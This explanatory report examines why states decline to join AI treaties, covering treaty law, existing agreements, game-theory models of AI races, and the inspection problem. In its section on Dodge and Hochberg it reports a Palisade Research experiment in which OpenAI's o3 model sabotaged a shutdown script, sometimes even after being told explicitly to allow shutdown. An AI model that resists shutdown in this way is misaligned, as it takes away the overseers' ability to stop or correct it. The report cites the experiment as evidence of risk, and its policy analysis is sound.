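# Why States Refuse to Join AI Treaties, and Whether Such Treaties Are Worth Their Cost

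## How states become bound by a treaty, and which AI agreements exist

An AI treaty is a written agreement between states, under international law, about how they develop, use or oversee artificial intelligence. Work on the first broad AI treaty began in 2019, and by early December 2026 governments had opened two multilateral treaties devoted to AI for signature. One is the 2024 convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The other establishes an organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai. There are also a larger number of non-binding declarations. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become.

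People disagree about why states hold back from AI treaties and whether the benefits of joining would outweigh the burdens. It is easy to confuse the debate because "refusing a treaty" can mean several different acts with different legal effects.

The most demanding proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model requires many chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 years on a single advanced chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and about a month on 100,000 such chips. American companies design the leading chips and train most of the leading models, and Chinese companies are their closest competitors, so a limit on frontier training that left out either country would leave much of that training unrestricted.

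The US government now often writes "super intelligence" in official texts where others write "AI". It used the phrase for the talks with Beijing that it announced in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in almost every field, but a US government text on "super intelligence" may well concern products already on sale.

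### From mandate to signature

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. Ratification matters less here because the rules grew out of long practice and states regard them as customary law, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains.

A treaty starts with a mandate, which is an instruction from a group of states or an international organisation to draft a text. The Council of Europe set up one committee in 2019 to study whether an AI convention was feasible, and another in 2022 to write and negotiate it. A government that opposes the whole idea has its best chance to stop it at this stage, especially under a consensus rule, which lets a decision pass only if no participating state objects. Blocking a mandate breaks no treaty, and if no text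 follows, no state takes on a duty. The 128 states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons work under a consensus rule, and in November 2026 they agreed to aim for an accord by 2028 without settling whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

During negotiation a state can stay away, or attend and press for weaker wording, without committing itself to anything. Delegates normally carry "full powers", a document from their government authorising them to negotiate or sign, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. A state can also help draft a treaty without signing it. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See all helped draft the European convention, but none of them is on the Council of Europe's list of signatories.

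Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption, but at an international conference two-thirds of those present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Council of Europe requires two-thirds of the votes cast in its Committee of Ministers and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit on the committee. A text can therefore be adopted over a government's objection, but adoption does not bind any state, including those that voted for it.

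Signature causes the most confusion. In some treaties, mostly routine ones between two governments, signature alone binds the parties. Large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, so a government that signs shows only that it supports the text and intends to continue the process. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory also has a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this as an obligation of good faith.

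A treaty might ban AI training runs above a certain size and require its parties to report the larger runs below that limit. A signatory that filed no reports would probably not breach any obligation, since the reporting duty does not yet apply to it. A signatory that rushed to finish a run above the limit before the ban took effect would be more likely to breach Article 18, although the article does not list forbidden acts and lawyers could reasonably disagree.

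A signatory can also end this duty easily. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapon sales that it had signed but never ratified. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, calls this "unsigning". A state that never signs does not take on even this limited duty.

### Ratification, entry into force and withdrawal

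A state that ratifies a treaty accepts it as binding. For a multilateral treaty, the government usually ratifies by depositing a formal document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. Domestic approval is a separate step that comes first, and the time between signature and ratification exists partly to allow for it. The European Parliament, for instance, consented to the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

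Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, with the same legal effect. Russia used acceptance in November 2026, when its prime minister signed a decree accepting the Shanghai agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). States that arrive after the negotiations can usually join by accession, which also has the same effect.

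The general law of treaties does not require a state that signs a treaty to ratify it, or to decide by any date whether to do so. A treaty's ratification gap is the share of its signatories that have not ratified it.

A state can also join a treaty but refuse part of it by making a reservation, which excludes or alters particular provisions for that state. A reservation is not allowed if the treaty forbids it or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Drafters can prohibit reservations if they expect governments to join while opting out of a burdensome clause. The Council of Europe convention permits only one reservation, for federal states.

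Even a state that has ratified a treaty is not bound until the treaty enters into force. This happens on the treaty's own terms, usually after a fixed number of ratifications, some of which must sometimes come from particular states. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state must first consent. The European convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed one, from the EU, which is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more, at least three of them from member states. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of these ratifications came on 10 January, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

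From that day the treaty is in force for each ratifying state, which is now called a party. A party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its own laws as an excuse, so refusing to perform is a breach. If one party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A single party can suspend its own performance if another's breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this, and a limit on AI training would plausibly be another.

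Any party to the European convention can lawfully withdraw at any time, with effect after roughly three months. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that there is no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that has such a right must give twelve months' notice. A party may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. Rapid progress in AI would be difficult to use as grounds for this plea, since anyone who negotiates an AI treaty today foresees it.

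Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. Without that consent, a treaty rule can bind the state only if the rule separately becomes customary law. A holdout, meaning a state that stays outside an agreement whose success depends on it, can therefore do everything the agreement forbids without breaking any promise.

### Treaties, declarations, understandings and pledges

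Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. Britain and China's 1984 "Joint Declaration" on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty, as the United Nations guide notes. More often, governments choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aims and accepting no obligation.

AI summits have produced joint political declarations with no legal force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues place the Bletchley and Seoul declarations of 2023 and 2024 closer to signalling than to lasting institutions. A government that endorses such a declaration can ignore it without a legal breach, and one that declines gives up no legal protection, though both choices have political consequences.

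Agreements between two governments can be binding or non-binding. The Kensington Treaty between Britain and Germany, which covers AI along with defence, quantum technology and space, took effect on 8 October 2026 when the two leaders exchanged their ratifications in Berlin, according to Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026). The US-China dialogue on AI is a looser understanding, so far an agreement to talk.

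Treaty law does not cover company pledges, because companies are not states, so foreign governments have no treaty right to demand that companies keep them. Six American firms signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

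### What an AI treaty could require

The content of a treaty matters as much to a government as its legal force. The most familiar treaty duties are duties to respect rights. The European convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give affected people a way to complain. It does not cover national defence. A party can meet these duties whatever other countries do, and loses little if a neighbour meets them badly.

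An incident-reporting duty would require a state to tell others when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. The Council of Europe convention has a milder reporting duty, under which each party describes what it has done to apply the treaty, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention also calls for testing AI systems "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes, and leaves each party to organise the tests. A stricter treaty could prescribe the tests and make states share the results, which could expose companies' secrets.

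Limits on weapons would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Limits on training would apply earlier, when a model is made, and would probably rest on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the treaty's duties apply. Those duties could range from giving notice of a large training run to not starting it. Neither existing AI treaty contains a compute threshold. The closest provision in the European convention requires each party to consider whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or ban.

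With both kinds of limit, a state that complies while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if neither had joined. Verification, which means collecting and judging evidence of whether parties keep their commitments, is therefore far more important than it is for a treaty on rights.

### The agreements from 2023 to December 2026

The Shanghai agreement, the newest treaty on the list, creates the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body to promote cooperation and global governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among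 the signatories. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes.

By November there were 38 founding states, and China said it had been the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date it entered into force, but gives the same date for the Russian decree of acceptance and may have confused the two.

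In the table, the figures for summit declarations are counts from around the time of each summit, and some hosts added names later.

| Agreement or attempt | Date | Legal force | Supporters | Notable absentees or objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | Declaration | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | Russia |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Recommendation | Adopted without a vote | None |
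| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Declaration | 10 states and the EU | China |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Treaty, not in force in October 2026 | 21 signatories, including the US; one ratification (EU) | China, Russia |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Declaration | About 60, including China | US, UK |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Declaration | 35 of the 85 states attending | US, China |
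| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Declaration | More than 80, including the US and China | None of the leading AI states |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | Treaty; entry into force unclear | 29 signatories at first, 38 by November | US and the rest of the G7; no EU state among the first 29 |
| US-China AI dialogue | Announced September 2026 | Bilateral understanding | 2 states | All others |
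| White House accord | September 2026 | Company pledge | 6 US companies | All non-US companies |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mandate of November 2026 | Negotiating mandate; force of any result left open | 128 states, by consensus | US, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules |

The United States and China appear together in the table only in rows that create no new binding rules on AI. Reluctance to take on legal obligations may partly explain their positions on the two treaties, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because they also turned down non-binding texts. The United States rejected both the Paris and A Coruña texts, and China supported the Paris text but rejected the A Coruña one.

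## Fear of falling behind rivals

A government may agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still refuse to limit its own AI because it fears that a rival will go ahead without it. This fear applies mainly to limits on weapons and on training frontier models, and much less to treaties on rights.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

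Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

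These payoffs don't include the danger of the race itself. Suppose that if either state races, each suffers an expected loss of *d*, perhaps from a war or an AI system that escapes human control. An expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 2.

| Choices | Payoffs without the shared danger | Payoffs with the shared danger |
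|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 − *d* for the racer, −*d* for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 − *d* each |

If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 from holding back too and 4 − *d* from racing, so holding back is better once *d* exceeds 1. If its rival races, the state gets −*d* from holding back and 1 − *d* from racing. Racing is then better by 1, however large *d* becomes, because the disaster may happen either way and a state that holds back also falls behind.

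When *d* is above 1, then, a state wants to restrain if its rival restrains and race if its rival races, and the obstacle is distrust. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, the expected payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*d* for restraint and 3*p* + 1 − *d* for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/*d*. A state needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will restrain if *d* is 1.25, but only more than 20% confident if *d* is 5.

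Each government acts on its own estimate of *d*, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race. A government that estimates *d* at 0.5 will race whatever its rival does. Even a rival that estimates *d* at 5 will do better by racing once it expects the first government to race.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two competing states would cut more corners than one, the expected loss is higher when both race. If the second racer adds more than 1 to that loss, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

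### Free-riding and relative gains

One reason a state may want to race alone is to free-ride, benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself. A free-rider is glad that the agreement exists and doesn't mind if the members prosper, as long as it gains more by staying out than it would by joining. The temptation is probably greatest for a country with a small AI industry, because its absence would barely change the overall danger.

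A state concerned with relative gains cares whether its rival gains more than it does. Suppose a treaty would raise one state's payoff from 1 to 3 and its rival's from 1 to 5. The first state would sign if it considered only its own payoff, which rises by 2. But the treaty would also leave it 2 behind a rival it had been level with, and a government concerned about that gap might refuse despite the gain.

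Concern about relative gains also weakens the effect of shared danger. Suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. In the two-state example, restraint is then the best reply to restraint only if *d* exceeds 5, rather than 1. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, no value of *d* is large enough, because a loss that hits both states equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Warnings that AI endangers everyone will do little to persuade a government that cares only about its lead.

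Penalties for staying out could deter a free-rider, but a government worried about relative gains would also want the benefits divided differently. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue mostly in relative terms in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect states to undermine any rules that restrict their ability to improve their "relative standing", and China to join a treaty only if joining gives it a comparative advantage.

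### Leaders, followers and lasting advantages

American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The leader and the follower will value a limit differently, and how each values it will depend a lot on the form it takes.

Suppose for simplicity that the whole gap comes from computing power, and that a treaty caps training runs at the size of the largest American run today. American developers would have to stop scaling up at once, while Chinese developers could continue for about seven months, until they reached the cap and erased the American lead. If the treaty instead froze each country's largest run at its present size, China would remain in second place for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States therefore has reason to object to the cap, and China to the freeze, even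 if both governments agree about the danger.

In practice, neither limit would preserve the two countries' ranking. Finke points out that a limit on computing power would not pause AI development, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms.

States inside a treaty could also fall behind one outside it. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The outsider would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest builders so far have needed about four months. Finke therefore recommends that parties be free to leave on four months' notice, so that they can resume in time to stay ahead. This would work only if the parties noticed the construction early and building did not become much faster.

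A right to leave a treaty is useful only if a state that leaves can catch up with its rivals. In many arms races, a state that discovers a rival cheating can restart its own programme and close the gap. But some people believe that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all others permanently. If they are right, a state that discovered the cheating too late could not retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter cheating.

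In the two-state example, suppose that a state which restrains alone gets −20 instead of 0, before subtracting *d*. With *d* at 5, the state would need to be more than 84% confident that its rival would restrain, up from 20%, for restraint to be its better choice. If the payoff for racing alone also rose from 4 to 20, even a state certain of its rival's restraint would do better to restrain only if *d* exceeded 17. Two governments that both believed they faced these payoffs would have almost nothing to offer each other, because no promise about future conduct could compensate for losing the race.

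*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The government regards these outcomes as equally bad. If it puts national survival first, it will go ahead, even at a 10% risk to human survival. With these numbers, a treaty would change the decision only if it lowered the probability of a Chinese project to below 10%.

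### The A Coruña summit on military AI

In February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed the final text, a non-binding set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

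The proposed restrictions were light. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also encouraged states to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The document (REAIM, 2026) opens by recognising that military AI can contribute to peace and improve the protection of civilians.

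Because the text was not binding, endorsing it did not require the restraint described in the two-state example, so a state that feared falling behind had little to lose. Rivalry could still explain the refusals if governments saw the principles as a step towards stricter rules. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which has little to do with a race against China.

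Earlier REAIM summits attracted more support. At The Hague in 2023, 57 states agreed on a "call to action", including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, by the count in Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The United States and China both endorsed it, though China recommended working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. (Reuters' 2026 report wrongly lists China as absent from this text.)

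Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 61 of the 96 countries at the 2024 summit endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. Government representatives described the blueprint as more action-oriented than the text from The Hague, Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

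The Seoul text also called for humans to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). This provision is probably not the only reason China stayed out, because China also stayed out of the A Coruña text, which omitted it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. By July 2026, the list of endorsements in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, still without either country.

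Rivalry alone does not easily explain the American record. The United States was competing with China in all three years, yet it endorsed the first two texts and refused the third. Between the second and the third, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A change in what the government wanted seems to explain the refusal better than a change in the strategic situation.

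### The argument that American leadership is safer than a treaty

Some American writers oppose any binding limit on AI because they think the world is safer if the United States stays ahead. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the American lead brings military and economic benefits that a treaty would put at risk. They expect other countries to catch up with or overtake the United States if it limits its own industry. They do not object to dialogue, but they claim that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that states in general cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened.

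McBride and Thierer also think people exaggerate the danger. They cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. In the two-state example, they would set *d* low, perhaps below 1, which would make racing the right choice even against a trusted rival.

Dodge and Hochberg take the danger more seriously. They cite an announcement by the American AI company Anthropic that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They also cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly instructed the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such capabilities. They disclose that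 an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section with these examples.

They reject treaties anyway, because they have almost no trust in China. They think Beijing wants AI arms control because American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, and because China, being behind, gains from anything that slows everyone else. They put the chance that a treaty would limit frontier work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". In the example, racing is the better choice when *p* is zero, however high *d* is.

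Their alternative is to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think the longer end is achievable with strict controls. So the policy would gain time but would not settle what happens after China builds its own supply.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits, and bases its case on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

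For AI, the Soviet case is much more troubling than Japan's. Japan's exit was public, so the other powers could respond, and short notice periods like Finke's would help states respond sooner. In the Soviet case, the states that complied did not know they needed to respond. R Street thinks AI carries a high degree of both risks, and argues that a compliant research programme would look the same as one that broke the rules.

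### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence make the race too dangerous to enter. Those assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

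Their main reason is the risk of war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories, with cyber or conventional weapons, before the project was finished. A rational rival would understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very difficult to hide. The rival might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then it would have to be close enough to have a real chance.

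Winning the race would bring further dangers. An AI system would have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm a great power before that power could respond, and such fast improvement would also make the system hardest for humans to control. If humans did control it, the company or agency in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end liberal democracy in the United States, which many supporters of the race want to protect.

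They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each, two that race get 1 each, a state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. Verification could therefore make restraint worthwhile even if it were far from perfect. They also expect that a state could use its own satellites to spot the huge data centres a rival would need to race.

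The threshold is low because the difference between 0 and 1 in the illustration is small, which reflects a belief that losing the race would be only slightly worse than taking part in it. That belief is plausible if the race would probably end in disaster. A government that thought it could race fairly safely and dreaded domination by its rival would see a much larger difference, so it would need much more confidence.

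The argument also covers fewer policies than its title might suggest. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They also distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a general technological lead, and they describe support for the latter as the dominant view in US politics. McBride and Thierer mostly defend keeping a general lead, so a reader could accept nearly everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and still agree with them about treaties on ordinary AI.

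### China's record and China's statements

Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that China would cheat is stronger than the evidence they offer for it. They say that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the duties, which is relevant, but trade deals are not arms control. They also describe Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. This shows how much those organisations want the chips, but the restrictions are American rules, not promises that China made. Their arms-control precedents are German and Soviet, and R Street's examples of defection are Japan, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq, so neither set includes China. This evidence doesn't justify treating Chinese cheating as certain, but it doesn't show that China would comply either, and a cautious government might reasonably refuse to rely on Chinese compliance.

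China's conduct at the REAIM summits also fits badly with the claim that Beijing wants AI agreements so that it can break them. A state planning to cheat should be happy to sign, especially when the text has no legal force, but China twice refused. It also stayed out of an American-led declaration on military AI that 45 countries joined in November 2023. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* quotes analysts who thought China preferred multilateral discussions to limits on its military options. McBride and Thierer cite the Seoul refusal as evidence that illiberal states won't take part in such agreements, but refusing to make a promise you don't want to keep is different from making it and cheating.

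At A Coruña, China's delegation called on all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and said China would not engage in an AI arms race, according to a Foreign Ministry statement translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In the same statement, the ministry said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of technological control (MLex, *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*, 2026). He also wanted AI governance centred on the UN (China Daily, 2026).

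We would expect these statements both from a government that sincerely fears a race, which would support Katzke and Futerman, and from a follower that wants the leader to slow down, which would support Dodge and Hochberg. Either government could easily make them, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, gave a franker but unofficial account of the refusals at A Coruña. According to Geopolitechs' summary, he argued that the United States feared rules would erode its first-mover advantage, while China, which was catching up quickly, wanted room to develop its own systems and thought the text could entrench Western dominance. In his reading, each also worried that the other would free-ride or break its commitments.

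If Jin is right, the two governments refused the same 20 principles for opposite reasons, one to keep its lead and the other to catch up. China's response to an offer of limits that bound both countries, and that each could check, would be better evidence of its intentions. If Beijing accepted such limits on its largest training runs, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that it only wants treaties it can evade.

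## Inspection and the exposure of secrets

A government may want every country, including its own, to limit its AI and still refuse to allow inspections. Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying, and even a government that intends to comply may fear how they would use the other information. Its refusal still looks to its rivals like a plan to cheat.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) make this fear their main explanation for arms races. Two rivals could in principle avoid the expense of a race by agreeing on the outcome they expect from it. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can make cheating visible by giving inspectors enough access, so they ask why states so rarely do.

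### A model of inspection

Their model has two states, called here the inspector and the host. In each period they divide something worth 1.

The inspector either offers the host a share or ends the game by taking costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The host decides whether to admit inspections, and accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can try to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, after which the host reveals its new strength to get a better bargain. If the attempt fails, the inspector detects it with probability *t*, and inspections raise *t*. A payoff one period away is worth *δ* times as much as a payoff now, so permanent peace is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) to the two states together.

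Under a deal, the host doesn't arm and the inspector gives it a larger share in return. If the inspector catches the host cheating, it withdraws this reward. The deal must meet two conditions, and the first is that inspections detect enough to deter cheating:

*δ*[*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is how much the two states save if the deal holds rather than collapses, which is also the most the inspector can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the host would be if it had newly armed than if it had been punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that a cheating host loses it. The right side is what the host expects to gain by arming, minus the cost. A host must therefore expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains.

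The second condition is that inspections don't make the host too vulnerable:

1 + *δW*(*t*) − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W*(*t*) is the inspector's payoff from a conflict after inspections that detect cheating with probability *t*. It rises with *t* if inspections reveal information that would help the inspector fight. *N* is the host's payoff once armed, *C* is its payoff if it fails to arm and has no deal, and the 1 is the value of the current period. The inspector could collect the information and then attack, while the host could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If these two options together are worth more than peace, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

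An invented example shows how the conditions can conflict. Let *δ* be 0.9, so that peace is worth 10. Without a deal, conflict leaves the inspector with 5 and the host with 4. Arming lowers the host's payoff by 0.45 and succeeds one time in five. If it succeeds, the host's payoff is 9. Without inspections, the inspector never detects a failed attempt to arm.

Suppose first that inspections reveal nothing except cheating. Then *S* is 1 and *G* is 5, so the first condition becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) ≥ 0.45, which requires *t* to be at least 37.5%. The second condition holds for any *t*.

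If what inspectors learn would shift 2*t* from the host to the inspector in a conflict, the second condition caps the inspector's conflict payoff at 5.5, so *t* can't exceed 25%. But a more exposed host has more to gain from arming, so the first condition now requires *t* to be at least 75%, and no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

| What the inspector would gain in a conflict | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is safe for the host | Can the two states agree? |
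|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.8*t* | 47% | 62.5% | Yes, between these levels |
| 2*t* | 75% | 25% | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. In an online appendix, they find that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

The model probably makes agreement on AI look too easy, because it treats arming only as an expense. A frontier training run can also produce a profitable product or help scientists. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they leave out limits that sacrifice civilian value, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to prevent motorised armies. If the civilian loss is large enough, a deal saves nothing, however good the inspections are. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, in arms control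 generally, both sides must be open to a deal before the design of its checks matters.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it repeatedly obstructed inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. Most of the obstruction was at presidential palaces and sites of Iraq's Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. The office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

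A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state plans to cheat. The same would be true if the United States or China refused to open its AI laboratories.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing Britain could defend it against Germany.

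The United States and the Soviet Union did accept inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it. Coe and Vaynman see this as a change in perceived risk. The Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, so a wish for better relations may have contributed.

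Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better-designed inspections would have prevented.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate would protect a state's secrets by reporting only whether the state was complying. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and Iraq still had good reason to think that American intelligence was using them.

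### Missiles, biotechnology and AI data centres

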